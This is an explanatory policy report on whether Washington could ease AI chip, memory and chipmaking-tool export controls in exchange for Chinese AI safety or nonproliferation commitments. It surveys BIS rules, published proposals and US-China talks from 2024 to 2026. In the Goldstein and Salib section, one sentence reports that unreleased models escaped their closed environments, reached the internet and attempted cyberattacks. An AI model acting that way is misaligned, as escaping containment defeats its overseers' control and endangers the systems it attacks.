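# Easing chip and equipment export controls in exchange for AI safety commitments from China

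## What do the export controls cover, and what would be traded for what?

The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the fast memory those chips need, and the machines that make both. Chinese AI developers and chipmakers want more of all three. Some researchers and policy writers have proposed that Washington relax some of these limits in exchange for a promise from Beijing to test powerful AI models for dangerous abilities, or to keep such models away from terrorists, criminals and other states.

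Export controls are rules that require government permission before listed goods, software or technology go to listed countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them, and exporters apply to it for licences. BIS reviews some applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse them, and others under "case-by-case review", meaning it weighs each on its merits. Through its foreign direct product rules, BIS also claims authority over many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, so it can stop a South Korean firm from selling memory chips to a Chinese one.

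### Chips, memory and tools

The amount of calculation that AI chips provide for training a model (building it from data) and running it for users is known as compute. To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which it introduced in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). TPP is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second, in trillions, doubled because each step counts as two operations, then multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved and summed over all the processors on the chip. A chip that performs 300 trillion such steps a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 300 × 8 = 4,800, the level at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for China. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also needs one if its performance density (TPP per square millimetre of silicon) is 5.92 or more.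 Without the density test, a buyer could get round the 4,800 threshold by wiring together many small, dense chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory dies beside a processor so that the processor spends less time idle, waiting for data. Every leading AI chip needs it, and firms in South Korea and the United States make most of it. BIS began controlling HBM in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. Separate stacks need a licence if they move more than 2 gigabytes a second for each square millimetre they occupy, while HBM inside a finished AI chip falls under the chip rule. The memory control therefore most affects Chinese companies that design their own processors, above all Huawei, and must obtain HBM for them. The control came late, and the research firm Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, blamed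 slow American rule-writing for giving China time to stockpile.

The controls also cover the tools used to make chips. A factory builds a chip in dozens of layers, and lithography tools print the circuit pattern for each layer on the silicon. The most advanced come from the Dutch firm ASML. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), BIS sorts these machines by the wavelength of their light, the finest pattern they can print and how precisely they can align each layer with the one below. The Dutch government also licenses ASML's exports, so Washington could not allow sales of the best machines to China on its own.

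A shipment of chips gives China a fixed amount of compute, while a shipment of chipmaking tools lets it keep making chips for years. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, such as those on tools, which are meant to hold back Chinese chip production permanently, from "transactional" controls, which Washington imposes to use in bargaining. Its example of a transactional control is the 2025 restriction on chip-design software, which the Trump administration imposed during the tariff fight and soon withdrew. In mid-2025, Rhodium Group expected the administration to ease limits on chips and keep those on tools.

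### From October 2022 to the present rules

The present system dates from October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS justified it mainly on military grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other arms, and also to monitor its citizens. A bargain over AI safety would therefore ease controls that Washington adopted for a different purpose, and the concerns that led to them would remain.

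The 2022 test for chips combined processing speed with how fast chips pass data to one another. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by making versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link test with TPP and performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weakened chip that stayed under the new limits but kept strong memory, which made it better suited to running models than to training them. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever that company's data centres are, as BIS reminded them in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

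The Biden administration tightened the controls twice more before it left office. The December 2024 rule covered HBM, added more chipmaking tools and extended US authority over foreign-made equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published in January, requires contract chipmakers to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips unless they have evidence otherwise. By then, according to Rhodium Group, Huawei had used two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, as fronts to obtain chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In the same week as the due diligence rule, BIS published a *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have extended chip licensing worldwide and controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most advanced closed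 models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework.

President Trump's own policy on chips has moved both ways. On 9 April 2025 his administration barred the H20 by a letter to Nvidia, without ever publishing a rule, and in July it promised licences for the same chip. On 8 December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, as a law-firm note on JD Supra recounts. BIS turned that announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It moves some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on these conditions:

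- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on commercial sale in the United States when the rule appeared.
- China and Macau together receive no more than half as much processing power, in that product, as American customers have received since its launch.
- The exporter certifies that the sales will delay no American order and take no factory capacity away from chips for American users.
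- The chips serve no military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological purpose. The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter gives BIS a list of the remote users it expects from China and seven other jurisdictions, Russia, Iran and North Korea among them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States, with no stake in the deal, checks a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

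If sales to China reached the limit, China would get a third of the chips the two countries buy between them. The limit is based on US sales since a chip's launch, so years of past sales increase the number China can buy. Chips above the performance threshold, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial.

These conditions apply only to companies and require nothing of the Chinese government. The closest thing to a nonproliferation term is a clause that bars cloud providers' customers from passing on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop those customers from releasing such models as open weights, which anyone can download and run. The administration justified the rule on commercial and technological grounds. In the BIS (2026) announcement, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS,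 said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Chinese companies could also rent what they could not buy. BIS had held in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on restricted chips in, say, a Malaysian data centre without anyone needing a licence for the service. On 19 November 2026 BIS narrowed that gap with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). (Following an executive order, the text has "Super Intelligence" wherever earlier rules had "Artificial Intelligence".)

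Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which is about 570 chips at the ceiling of the January rule. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to pick products or posts for their users.

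The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. The rule leaves chip factories fewer ways to overcome the January 2025 presumption, and it formally repeals the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights.

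BIS reviews applications for the new remote-access licences case by case, so the licence requirement is not a ban. It also gives Washington something more to trade, because before November 2026 there was no general control on renting compute abroad to relax.

### How Washington loosens a control

The narrowest way to ease the controls is to grant a licence. BIS approves a particular exporter, product and buyer, and has both restricted and licensed sales of the H20. It can refuse the next application, but that does not bring back chips already shipped.

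Raising the performance threshold for licensing would let every seller export the newly exempt chips without a license. BIS has kept that threshold at 4,800, but in January 2026 it added a second one at 21,000, below which it reviews license applications case by case. Rhodium Group calls this approach a "sliding scale", in which the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, and contrasts it with the Biden administration's "freeze-in-place", which kept the limit fixed so that the American lead would widen.

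BIS can also suspend a rule. In September 2025, its *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extended its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to every firm at least half owned by listed companies. Weeks later the two governments reached a trade truce. According to a White House account reported by Fortune (2025), China paused sweeping controls on rare-earth magnets and the United States rolled back an expansion of its curbs. BIS suspended the affiliates rule for a year, then extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The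 two governments have therefore matched each other's temporary easing before, although neither side's measures concerned AI safety.

The last method is for officials to drop a restriction they were about to impose, which leaves almost no written record. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that BIS had orders to avoid tough moves on China during trade talks (The Star, *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says*, 2025). In February 2026, the administration shelved several more technology curbs before a planned summit (Semafor, *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs*, 2026). Beijing appears to value this restraint. One person told Reuters that the Chinese side understands "stabilization" to mean no new export controls at all (The Standard, *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*).

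BIS can ease or restore a control quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it change its rules without advance notice or public comment. The January 2026 rule, for example, took effect on the day it appeared.

### What China would promise

The commitments proposed for China are of two kinds. A safety commitment covers how a country tests, releases or limits its own AI models. For example, China might require its leading developers to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to withhold any that could. A nonproliferation commitment covers who else gets hold of dangerous AI. China might promise to stop its companies from supplying North Korea or a criminal gang with a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks.

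A promise not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models would count as both a safety commitment and a commitment to limit the spread of those models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. In other cases, a country could keep one kind of commitment without the other. It could test its models carefully and still sell them to anyone, or guard them closely from outsiders while taking few precautions at home.

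### The exchange and its difficulties

The United States would let China have a specified amount of the chips, memory, chipmaking tools or rented compute that it now withholds. In exchange, China would accept a specified limit on its AI models or on who may obtain them.

Whether that is a good trade depends first on how much the goods are worth to China, which has its own reasons to rely less on American suppliers. China's compliance would also be harder to verify, because outsiders cannot easily inspect an unreleased model inside a Chinese company, whereas an American laboratory can test a batch of chips before it leaves port. Once chips arrive in China, Washington can no longer use them as leverage, and a concession made under pressure may invite more pressure. Beijing has to judge how far to trust an offer from a government that barred the H20 chip in April 2025 and in July promised to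 license it.

A president who offered to ease the controls would also need consent at home. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule when it came out, saying that America's most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

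## Who has proposed the trade, and on what terms?

The plainest case for the trade comes from Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He argued for it in the New York Times in April 2026, and more fully a month later in an interview, The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Other writers had already sketched versions of the exchange, most modelled on the treaties that govern nuclear material. In October 2026 two academics proposed using threats to get a deal from Beijing.

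### Mallaby's sweetener

Mallaby told The Wire China that he would not give up the chip controls unilaterally. He said Washington could open talks with the controls in place, and if it then needed a "sweetener" to close an agreement, loosening or removing them "would be a trade worth considering". He did not specify any chips, quantities or schedule in the interview.

China would accept the same rules as the United States. Each government would review powerful models before release and decide how companies may release them, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Neither would let companies publish the weights of dangerous models.

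That last condition is central to the deal. Mallaby explained why in a podcast debate with a colleague, Chris McGuire, who had worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House (the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*). Hackers in Mexico had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT in a large cyberattack, and both companies cut them off when they found out. The companies could not have done that with an open-weight model, and attackers can also strip out such a model's safeguards. McGuire agreed that Washington should get serious about limiting open models, but warned that doing so raises free-speech problems in American law. Besides easing chip controls, Washington would therefore have to bind American developers to a rule that a strong lobby opposes.

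Mallaby expects Beijing to see the appeal, since it already regulates its internet closely and does not want to arm criminals. He also thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough. No third country has its own full supply of chips, data centres and models, so the others would have to go along.

His interviewer, Eliot Chen, noted that a Chinese chief executive had told Mallaby the company might not be able to keep its models open for much longer. Chen questioned why Washington should make concessions if Chinese developers are going to stop publishing their strongest models anyway. Mallaby replied that Beijing might restrict a dangerous model at home and still let companies export an open version, because disruption on Western networks might suit it. If he is right, Washington would get limits on model exports and a set of common standards in return for the chips,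 but not restraint inside China, which Beijing would probably choose for the sake of its own stability.

Mallaby once defended the controls. In January 2023 he wrote in their favour in the Washington Post, thinking it plausible that they would keep frontier AI out of China's hands and give the United States a big lead. Then Chinese labs, starting with DeepSeek in early 2025, kept producing models that he estimates are three to six months behind the American ones. He came to think that a lead of that size matters less than how quickly a country puts AI to work. Financial Radars' *Op-Ed* (2026) reports that his April article also said Chinese firms had got round the controls by renting data centres abroad, a gap that BIS has since narrowed.

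Mallaby was also influenced by an eight-day book tour of Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, during which he visited Huawei, Ant Group and Hikvision and had about 30 conversations on AI. People kept bringing up safety unprompted, contrary to what his friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect. This is thin evidence for a change of national policy. His Chinese publisher arranged the tour around the audience for a book about AI, who are more likely than most officials to have thought about its risks. His translator also told him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating AI development. The trip does count against the common claim in Washington that nobody in China cares about AI safety, but Mallaby did not claim to know whether China's decision-makers would trade anything for chips.

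Mallaby is willing to give up the controls because he thinks they slow China only a little, but Beijing may then place little value on their removal. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) starts from a similar premise, that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, and its title gives the less hopeful conclusion. Mallaby's best answer is that the controls hurt China in other ways. They badly disrupted some of its most important companies, and he thinks anyone on the receiving end would see "an act of aggression". Beijing might therefore value their removal more than a few months of progress would justify.

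Some other specialists share that last point but don't propose a trade. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, wrote that a strategy of denying China technology would make technical talks on safety harder, according to the news site Domino Theory. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire doubts that Beijing would make or keep robust promises. He would pair the talks with tighter controls.

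### Goldstein and Salib's threat

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) want a larger promise than Mallaby does. They propose a "pacing" deal, under which both countries would slow down. They wrote in October, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of frontier AI, and after unreleased models had broken out of the closed environments in which companies ran them, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks.

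Goldstein and Salib start from the premise that China will not sign a deal that would leave it permanently in second place. Even equal terms could do this, because if both countries slow by the same amount, whichever is ahead at signing stays ahead. They conclude that Washington must be ready to use "the threat of throttling", or choking off something China depends on, to bring about a mutual deal. If the threat is credible, Beijing would have to weigh second place against falling further behind, rather than against a chance to catch up.

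How close this comes to exchanging chips for promises depends on what Washington would throttle. If it threatened to throttle chips or rented compute, China would gain from signing only that the controls got no tighter, and it would receive nothing that it cannot buy today. Washington would then have no shipments to regret if China broke its word. But it can offer to hold back a threat only until it acts on it. Since the November rule on remote access, for example, Washington can no longer offer to leave rented compute alone, only to relax the restriction, which would be a sweetener like Mallaby's.

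The second-place problem would affect Mallaby's own deal much less, because the deal would govern the release of models but not the speed of development. China could sign it and keep trying to catch up.

### Chips for countries that pass inspection

Two plans from 2024 would create a general rule, open to many countries, rather than a bargain with Beijing. Only countries that regulate AI well could buy the best chips.

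*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech on nuclear energy, proposes that member states commit to regulating their own frontier AI to common safety standards, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping chips, cloud computing and high-risk model weights away from outsiders who might undercut the other two commitments. Each government would write the standards into its own law. Experts from an international body would carry out inspections, members would assess one another, and powerful members would also use their intelligence services. A member that cheated would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

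O'Keefe wanted America's democratic allies at the core of the framework and left open whether non-democracies could join. He gave a reason for letting China in, writing that the framework would be "seriously weakened" without China if the country succeeds in building its own chip industry. But China would then become indispensable to the framework just as the offer of foreign chips lost most of its appeal.

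Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out the same idea in more detail at Cambridge University. To qualify under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country would adopt rules of roughly this kind:

- Companies notify the government before the largest training runs, and perhaps in time seek its approval.
- They protect model weights from theft.
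- They report on the use of their biggest data centres and admit auditors.
- They submit models to independent safety tests, on which regulators could base a decision to allow release.

A new International AI Agency would set the standards and check compliance. Countries that it found compliant could buy advanced chips in large numbers. If a country failed, the exporting states could reconsider it after it had fixed the problems.

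The exporting states would first give each advanced chip an identity number and log every transfer in a registry, which could begin with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Next they would make each holder responsible for missing chips, with random audits. Later they would require security features in the chips. Sales would depend on the agency's findings only at the last stage. Belfield expected the process to take years or decades.

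Belfield thinks chips make a good reward because each generation becomes outdated within years or even months, so nobody can usefully hoard them. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, and the seller can stop at any time. This partly answers the worry that Washington loses its leverage once chips reach China. The answer is weaker for the most advanced chipmaking equipment, which Belfield would put under the same rule but which keeps working for years.

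Belfield notes that the present controls cut China off completely, while his agreement would offer a way to loosen them if China's assurances could be verified. Yet he expects the International AI Agency to include American allies but not China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese anger at the export controls and fears of espionage. Countries outside the agency could not accumulate chips, so China would have no way to qualify in practice unless the agency admitted it or agreed to inspect a non-member.

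*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, proposes that the United States and China together lead a coalition to halt the advance of dangerous AI while preserving access to current applications. China would help run this regime from the start, rather than having to apply to join a group of its rivals.

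### From tariffs to a treaty

A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, which its author also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that Trump and Xi Jinping negotiate a treaty against the development of unsafe AI. Trade talks had just produced large temporary cuts in tariffs between the United States and China, and the author wanted the two leaders to use that opening. The treaty would restrict nothing until models came close to being able to cause harm on a global scale. A network of national AI safety institutes, enlarged to include China, would decide when that point had come. Governments would use their control of compute to make developers cooperate. After a deal they would do this "on equal terms", in place of Washington's unilateral hardware controls.

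The case for this design is that it would ease two problems. Neither country wants to regulate first and give the other an advantage, and a treaty lets them move together. Nobody knows when the dangerous systems will arrive, and a conditional rule imposes little burden until they do.

As a trade for chips, though, the conditional design has a flaw. If "equal terms" means that the American controls end at signing, China would get its chips at once, while its obligations would bind only when some model came near the danger line, possibly years later. The tariff truce does not help much here, because the two sides were lifting the same kind of measures and could restore them quickly.

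### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Mallaby, O'Keefe and Belfield all draw on the history of nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and could obtain civilian nuclear technology. Members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to those countries only under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, which include inspections. Belfield and O'Keefe treat chips as the equivalent of uranium. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies are involved. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each sensitive nuclear item, against one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, nearly all of them in the United States or allied countries.

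Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who knows the NPT well, raised the main objection with Mallaby, who relayed it to The Wire China. Nuclear weapons are easy to tell apart from civilian reactors, but the harmless and dangerous uses of AI are much harder to separate, so it would be hard to define what a treaty forbids. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can find the same flaws for a thief. O'Keefe concedes the point about hardware, since AI chips have far more benign uses than highly enriched uranium.

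Goldsmith's objection is most damaging to a treaty that lists forbidden uses. Belfield avoids part of it by regulating the size of training runs, because inspectors can identify a very large run without judging what the model is for. Mallaby also avoids part of it, by regulating how models are released. But somebody would still have to decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and there is no agreed threshold comparable to the enrichment level at which uranium becomes weapons-grade.

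Rules about quantity also become less effective over time, because the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is fixed by physics. McGuire described a future in which a small open model on a personal computer could do what now worries governments. Belfield accepts that his plans would lose much of their value if developers found much more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training over many sites.

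The comparison with the NPT is weakest on payment. The treaty offered civilian nuclear technology as a reward to countries without the bomb. The Soviet Union already had the bomb, and backed the treaty because it too wanted fewer nuclear states. In Mallaby's proposal, China takes the Soviet Union's role as the rival whose cooperation makes the system work, but it also collects the reward. If the shared interest is as strong as Mallaby says, China should be willing to sign without any chips, as McGuire argues in reply. He recalled that Washington cooperated quietly with the Russians on coded locks for nuclear weapons, which protect against thieves and rogue officers, while opposing them on many other fronts.

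Belfield and O'Keefe instead compare China to a country without nuclear weapons, which buys on conditions that others set. Belfield acknowledges that critics have called the nuclear system unfair because it divides countries in this way. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse a permanently lower rank.

The nuclear precedent also suggests that a deal could be slow. McGuire pointed out that China joined the NPT only in 1992. By Belfield's account, the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not agree its model for inspections until the early 1970s. Mallaby's more modest claim about the precedent is stronger. Washington made nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union even though the Soviets had put missiles in Cuba, so distrust alone does not rule out a deal.

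Beijing may not like the precedent of Cold War arms control either. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, who had met Communist Party advisers and AI lab directors in China, recalls telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire likewise says Beijing believes the Americans used arms control to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. Both are American accounts of Chinese opinion, and Mallaby met people who sounded more open.

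### The proposals side by side

The proposals differ mainly in when, if ever, Washington would give China something. It would provide a sweetener when the agreement is signed, but a reward only after China had proved its good conduct. If Washington merely agreed not to carry out a threat, it would give China nothing.

| Proposal | Kind of exchange | What Washington would do | What China would do | China's place |
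|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby, in The Wire China | Sweetener | Keep the chip controls during talks, then loosen or remove them if a deal requires it | Review models before release and stop open-weight release of dangerous ones | Partner, under the same rules as the United States |
| The article in the South China Morning Post | Sweetener | Replace its own hardware controls with compute rules on equal terms, after signing | Halt unsafe AI once the danger line is near, and join the network of safety institutes | Partner, under the same rules as the United States |
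| Belfield | Reward for verified conduct | Allow large chip purchases once the agency finds a country compliant | Regulate frontier training, track chips and accept monitoring | Eligible in principle, but Belfield expects an agency without it |
| O'Keefe | Reward for verified conduct | Give members access to chips and cloud computing, and expel those that cheat | Adopt common safety standards, share benefits and keep the technology from outsiders | Left open |
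| Goldstein and Salib | Threat withheld | Refrain from throttling China | Slow frontier development together with the United States | Must not be fixed in second place |

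## Have chips and AI safety been traded in the talks so far?

Neither government has adopted any of these proposals, and there is no public record of the United States trading chips for Chinese commitments on AI. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI at a handful of meetings since May 2024, and over the same period the United States has loosened and tightened its chip export controls. It loosened them for money and to calm the trade war, at times when the two governments were not holding official talks on AI.

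### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023 the United States and China agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, judged the results modest in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

The delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. By American accounts, the Chinese side raised chip controls instead of technical risks. The Chinese foreign ministry's public statement on the meeting also protested American restrictions on Chinese AI.

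Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* gives a reason why China might have raised export controls in the talks without acting in bad faith. Beijing seems to have seen the dialogue as another way to steady the relationship, much like the earlier climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Diplomats responsible for the whole relationship would naturally bring up the controls, one of its largest grievances. But nothing public suggests that the Chinese delegation named anything it would do about AI if the controls were lifted, or that the Americans asked.

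In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, written as the 2026 talks approached, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Washington did not ease chip controls in exchange, and the next month BIS imposed its first controls on high-bandwidth memory. Washington did not need to offer a concession, because each side wanted the same assurance from the other and neither had shown any wish to let AI launch its nuclear weapons.

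The Geneva channel then lapsed. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue recalled that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire". Xiao (2026) of Tsinghua University noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that, by September 2026, the United States and China had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

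### Chips for money, 2025

Trump's two big relaxations of chip controls both came during that gap. In August 2025, a month after his administration reversed its ban on the H20, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from selling the chip in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. In December, he allowed H200 sales to China on similar terms, with the government taking 25%.

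In both cases Washington negotiated the price with an American company and did not ask Beijing for any commitment on AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the July reversal to the talks over rare-earth magnets, so China may have made concessions on rare earths in exchange for access to the H20.

A share of revenue also gives Washington a financial reason to keep approving chip sales to China, because the government earns more as more chips are sold. A safety condition would instead give it a reason to stop sales if China broke its commitments.

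The H200 deal had brought in little by late 2026. In May, CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* noted that the Commerce Department had reportedly issued licences, but that no H200s had reportedly shipped to China because Beijing was restricting purchases. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described "a paucity of orders". But the deal set a precedent that makes a safety bargain harder, because Chinese firms can now buy the H200 legally if they get a licence and Nvidia pays the fee. A negotiator who wanted a safety promise would have to offer something better than the H200 or threaten to cut off H200 sales.

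Trump and Xi discussed chips when they met in South Korea in October 2025, and Trump said afterward that China would talk to Nvidia about buying its chips, Fortune reported. The same meeting produced a deal on drugs that was much closer in form to the trade Mallaby and others propose. Trump cut a tariff he had imposed over fentanyl, lowering average US tariffs on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, and the two sides agreed to keep working against the illicit flow of the drug. By September 2026 China had moved to control exports of two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, which the White House welcomed.

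In the fentanyl arrangement, Washington gave economic relief and Beijing agreed to keep something dangerous from spreading. Easing chip controls in return for an AI nonproliferation commitment would be a similar trade. The fentanyl arrangement is easier to enforce, because customs officers can seize chemicals and a president can reimpose a tariff, whereas published models and delivered chips cannot be recalled.

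### Beijing, May 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with formidable cyberattack abilities, brought the governments back to the subject. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials from both countries quietly explored reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough*.

In DigiChina's specialist forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society said Beijing at first dismissed Mythos as American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It then began to worry that American firms could build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese telecoms and infrastructure exposed. That worry gives Beijing a motive to talk about AI safety that has nothing to do with chips, and it suggests something else Washington might offer. In the same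 forum, Paul Triolo said the United States should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of such models. Help in patching Chinese networks might be worth more to Beijing than another shipment of processors, and it would not add to China's stock of compute.

Many observers expected chips to be on the agenda anyway. Fudan University researchers noted the attention to chip controls and recounted how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, boarded the presidential plane when it stopped to refuel in Alaska, though he was not on the White House's list of 16 business leaders. But Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said afterwards that the two sides had not discussed chip export controls. CSIS interpreted Trump's comments on the flight home to mean that the presidents had said little about technology beyond working together on shared AI safety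 standards.

China announced the main result on AI. On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already mentioned the plan, as The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* noted, but Washington had issued no matching statement when CSIS wrote its assessment. The Chinese announcement gave no date. If Beijing had seen AI talks as a favour to the Americans, it would have had reason to delay the announcement until it got something in return.

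### Washington, September 2026

By July, Reuters had learned that Bessent would lead the American side in the first AI talks of Trump's second term. Triolo told Reuters that the two sides might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, but probably would not solve any major problem (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*).

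The 2026 AI talks took place within the trade negotiations, the weekend before Xi's visit to the White House. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called them the "first dialogue" on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The same round covered tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. National security officials and diplomats had run the AI channel in 2024, but in 2026 the treasury secretary handled both AI and tariffs. That makes an exchange much easier to arrange, since one team could make trade concessions in return for AI commitments, though no sign has emerged that it tried.

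The leaders met on 24 September, and each government published its own account. According to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). SI is the administration's preferred name for AI. The next session would come by November. The one-page Chinese statement gave little detail but matched on these points, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

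Berkowitz noted that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what one government would have to tell the other. Even if they settled both points, the channel would fall short of a safety commitment, because it would let officials talk after something had gone wrong but would not oblige anyone to test a model or keep it off the market.

The September summit also upset an assumption behind most of the proposals, that Washington wants safety promises and has to persuade Beijing to make them. In public, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) put it. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president who doesn't want limits on AI has no reason to trade chips for them. Xi's position was also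 easy to take, because rules that slow everyone down hurt the country in front most, and he had not offered to bind Chinese developers first.

Chip controls stayed on the trade side of the agenda. The leaders extended the truce by only two months. According to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), this pushed technology restrictions into the next round, along with tariffs, rare earths and Chinese purchases of American goods. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) also lists technology competition among the questions left open.

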